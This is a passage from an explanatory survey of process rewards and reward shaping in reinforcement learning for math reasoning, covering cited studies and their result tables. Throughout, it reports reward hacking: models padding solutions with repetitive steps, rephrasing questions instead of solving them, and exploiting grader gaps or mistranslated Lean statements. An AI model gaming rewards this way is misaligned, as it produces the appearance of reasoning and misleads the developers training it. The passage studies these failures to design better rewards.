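When the bonuses are summed over a solution of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving Φ(T) − Φ(0). The starting potential Φ(0) depends only on the problem. If every finished solution has the same potential, usually zero, then all solutions to a problem receive the same total bonus. The bonuses then change when the model gets its reward but not which solutions earn the most, so the best policy (the way of choosing steps that earns the highest average reward) stays the same.

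Learned step scores usually break this condition because most developers reward the score itself instead of the change in score. Each extra step then adds more reward. Rewarding the change would remove the incentive to pad, because a step that leaves the score the same would add nothing. But the total bonus would then depend on the final score, which a PRM doesn't keep the same for all finished solutions, so the model could still gain by ending with something the PRM scores highly. Setting the final potential to zero closes this loophole, because the last change then cancels the bonus from the earlier steps.

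A drawback of this guarantee is that a proof and a lucky guess still earn the same total if the answer check supplies the underlying reward. Shaping can help a model find right answers sooner, but a developer who wants it to reason soundly rather than guess needs a reward that changes which policy is best.

### Rewarding progress

Exact progress meets the condition because its total over a solution is R − V(0), where R is the result of the answer check and V(0) is the solver's starting chance of success. Adding α times this total to the answer reward gives (1 + α)R − αV(0), which ranks solutions in the same order as R.

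Setlur and colleagues build on potentials, but leave out the progress of later steps when they credit a step. The credit is the model's chance of success after the step, plus α times the step's own progress. The guarantee no longer applies, because a step can receive a bonus that later steps never cancel.

If the team had measured progress with the model being trained, the bonus would not have changed the direction of the update. They therefore used a different model, which they call the prover. A step earns credit if it helps the prover, even when the solution ends in a wrong answer. This encourages the trained model to explore promising beginnings.

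Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were over 7% more accurate when trained with this method than with an outcome reward model alone. The method also needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the accuracy of outcome-only training. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though they surpassed it after a few updates.

Rewarding each step for the prover's chance of success, rather than for the change in that chance, worked badly. When the prover was strong, the trained models learned to rephrase the question and never solve it. A strong prover can succeed from a rephrased question, so rephrasing gets a high reward even though it barely changes the prover's chance of success.

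The team measured only final answers, and a progress reward can still favour "x = 3 because 3 is prime".

### Using agreement to select solutions

Step scores can also be used to select which solutions to train on, without being added to the reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) sample more solutions than they need. They keep the solutions with right answers that have the highest average step scores, along with solutions with wrong answers, chosen either at random or for having the lowest step scores. They balance the two groups as far as possible, then train with the usual answer reward.

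They compared this with answer-only training and with adding the average step score to the answer reward. The table shows average accuracy on five problem sets.

| Starting model | Answers only | Step scores added | Step scores select right answers | Step scores select both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
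| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

All three models did worse with the step scores added than with answer-only training. Their solutions grew longer and filled with repetitive steps, a kind of padding that averaging step scores encourages. Performance dropped most for the Llama model, perhaps because the PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models. Using the same scores to choose among wrong answers also hurt that model slightly.

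Selection gives a model less to exploit, but padding can still help, because a higher average step score makes a correct answer more likely to stay in the training set. To guard against this, Ye and colleagues penalize solutions with only one step or too many.

The filter is also less precise than one might assume from its results. Anthropic's Claude, acting as judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the right-answer solutions that the 7B model wrote before training. Keeping the better-scoring half of the right-answer solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, but dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. Claude found flaws in 6% of the right-answer solutions the model wrote after training with the filter, and in 8% after answer-only training. No human annotators checked these rates.

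### Does the reasoning improve?

Uesato and colleagues did have people read the steps. Their training also worked by selection. In one version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on the one the ORM scored highest. In another, it wrote 96 candidates for each step, continued from the one the PRM scored highest, and trained on the resulting solution without checking the answer. A reward model also selected the final solutions on the test.

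| Starting point | Further training | Selected by | Wrong answers | Trace error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Answers only | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
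| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows are the clearest comparison because they share the same starting point and final selection. Training against the ORM instead of the answer check cut the trace error rate by more than half, probably because the ORM's outputs tended to match human step labels. That agreement may not hold on harder problems.

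For models first trained on human solutions, further training hardly changed the trace error rate, which was already 3.5% to 4.4%. Differences this small mean little, because the 3.4% error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8% depending on whether one annotator or both had to report an error.

Math-Shepherd compared training with a reward after every step to training with a single reward at the end from an outcome reward model. Mistral-7B scored 84.1% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH with step rewards, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% with the outcome reward. With Llama 2 7B, step rewards led by 2.4 points on GSM8K but only 0.8 points on MATH. These gains may not reflect better reasoning, because the paper measured only final answers and its process reward model predicts whether a step will lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is sound.

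A program can check the steps exactly if the problems are artificial. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated word problems from graphs that record which quantities depend on which. Their program converted each solution into a graph and compared it with the problem's original graph. They trained models with 100 million parameters on problems of 11 to 14 operations, then tested them on problems of 15 to 20.

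Adding the step check to the reward raised the success rate on a single attempt by 4–5%. Putting 80% of the weight on the steps worked well, and rewarding the answer only when every step was correct brought further gains. But the test also counted an attempt as a success only if every step was correct, so training with the step check directly rewarded what the test measured.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the reward's weight on matching the steps of a reference trace from 0 to 1. When only final answers were rewarded, reinforcement learning made models worse at abductive tasks, which ask for an explanation of some observations. A weight of 0.2 on the steps was enough to reverse this decline.

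Rewarding steps for matching a reference can also make reasoning worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched the reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. Accuracy was 63.7% with this reward alone, 53.8% with the answer reward alone, and 49.3% with a mixture that put 10% of the weight on steps.

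On 45 questions, 22% of the step-trained model's traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% after answer-only training and 56% before any training. A mixed reward with 90% of the weight on steps did best, at 60%. These figures contradict Palandye and colleagues' summary, which describes the step-trained model's traces as more valid. That model wrote long solutions that sometimes contradicted themselves, even when the individual calculations were right. With so few questions, the exact order is uncertain, but the drop to 22% is large enough to take seriously.

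### Proofs and formal checkers

When the task is to write a proof, the grade covers the whole argument, so there is no separate final-answer score that could outweigh the step scores. DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 this way in 2025. It trained one model to grade proofs and used those grades as the reward for writing them. It also trained a check on whether the faults the grader listed were real, because a grader could otherwise give the right grade for invented reasons. The reward is still only as accurate as the grader, and a model can learn to write proofs with the kinds of gaps the grader tends to miss.

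A formal proof checker such as Lean removes that weakness. It accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the strictest rule in the first table applies automatically, without depending on a grader's judgement. Credit assignment remains a problem for failed attempts, which may contain many good steps.

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Lean to divide credit within a single response. Each problem gives premises and a claim, and the model must decide whether the claim is true, false or unknown. It writes one argument that the claim is true, one that it is false and one that the premises don't settle it. The whole response earns a reward for its final answer and format. Each argument also earns its own reward, which affects only the words in that argument, and Lean checks the proofs in the first two arguments.

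On 1,700 questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 90.0% before this training and 92.7% after training with the shared reward alone. Adding the separate rewards raised the average by about one percentage point, to 93.7%. Training with random rewards reached 91.9%, so even the shared reward added little beyond that.

Crediting the wrong argument lowered accuracy far more than not crediting the arguments separately. Accuracy fell to 90.8% when Chen and colleagues spread each argument's reward over the whole response, and to 72.8% when they swapped the rewards for the arguments for and against the claim.

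The full system reached 96.5%, but it also used Lean's error messages to repair proofs during the test. Without those repairs, it scored below the 94.7% reached by LogicReward, another method that trains with feedback from a theorem prover.

Lean still can't confirm that a formal statement matches the question, and AI tools had translated these problems into Lean. If a translator turns "3 is the larger root" into "3 is a root", the model can earn full reward for a valid proof that never compares the roots. A translation with contradictory premises is worse, because both the claim and its opposite have valid proofs. In VeriLogic, the argument that the premises leave a claim unsettled has no formal proof, so its reward depends on the answer key and on whether the argument is consistent with the rest of the response.
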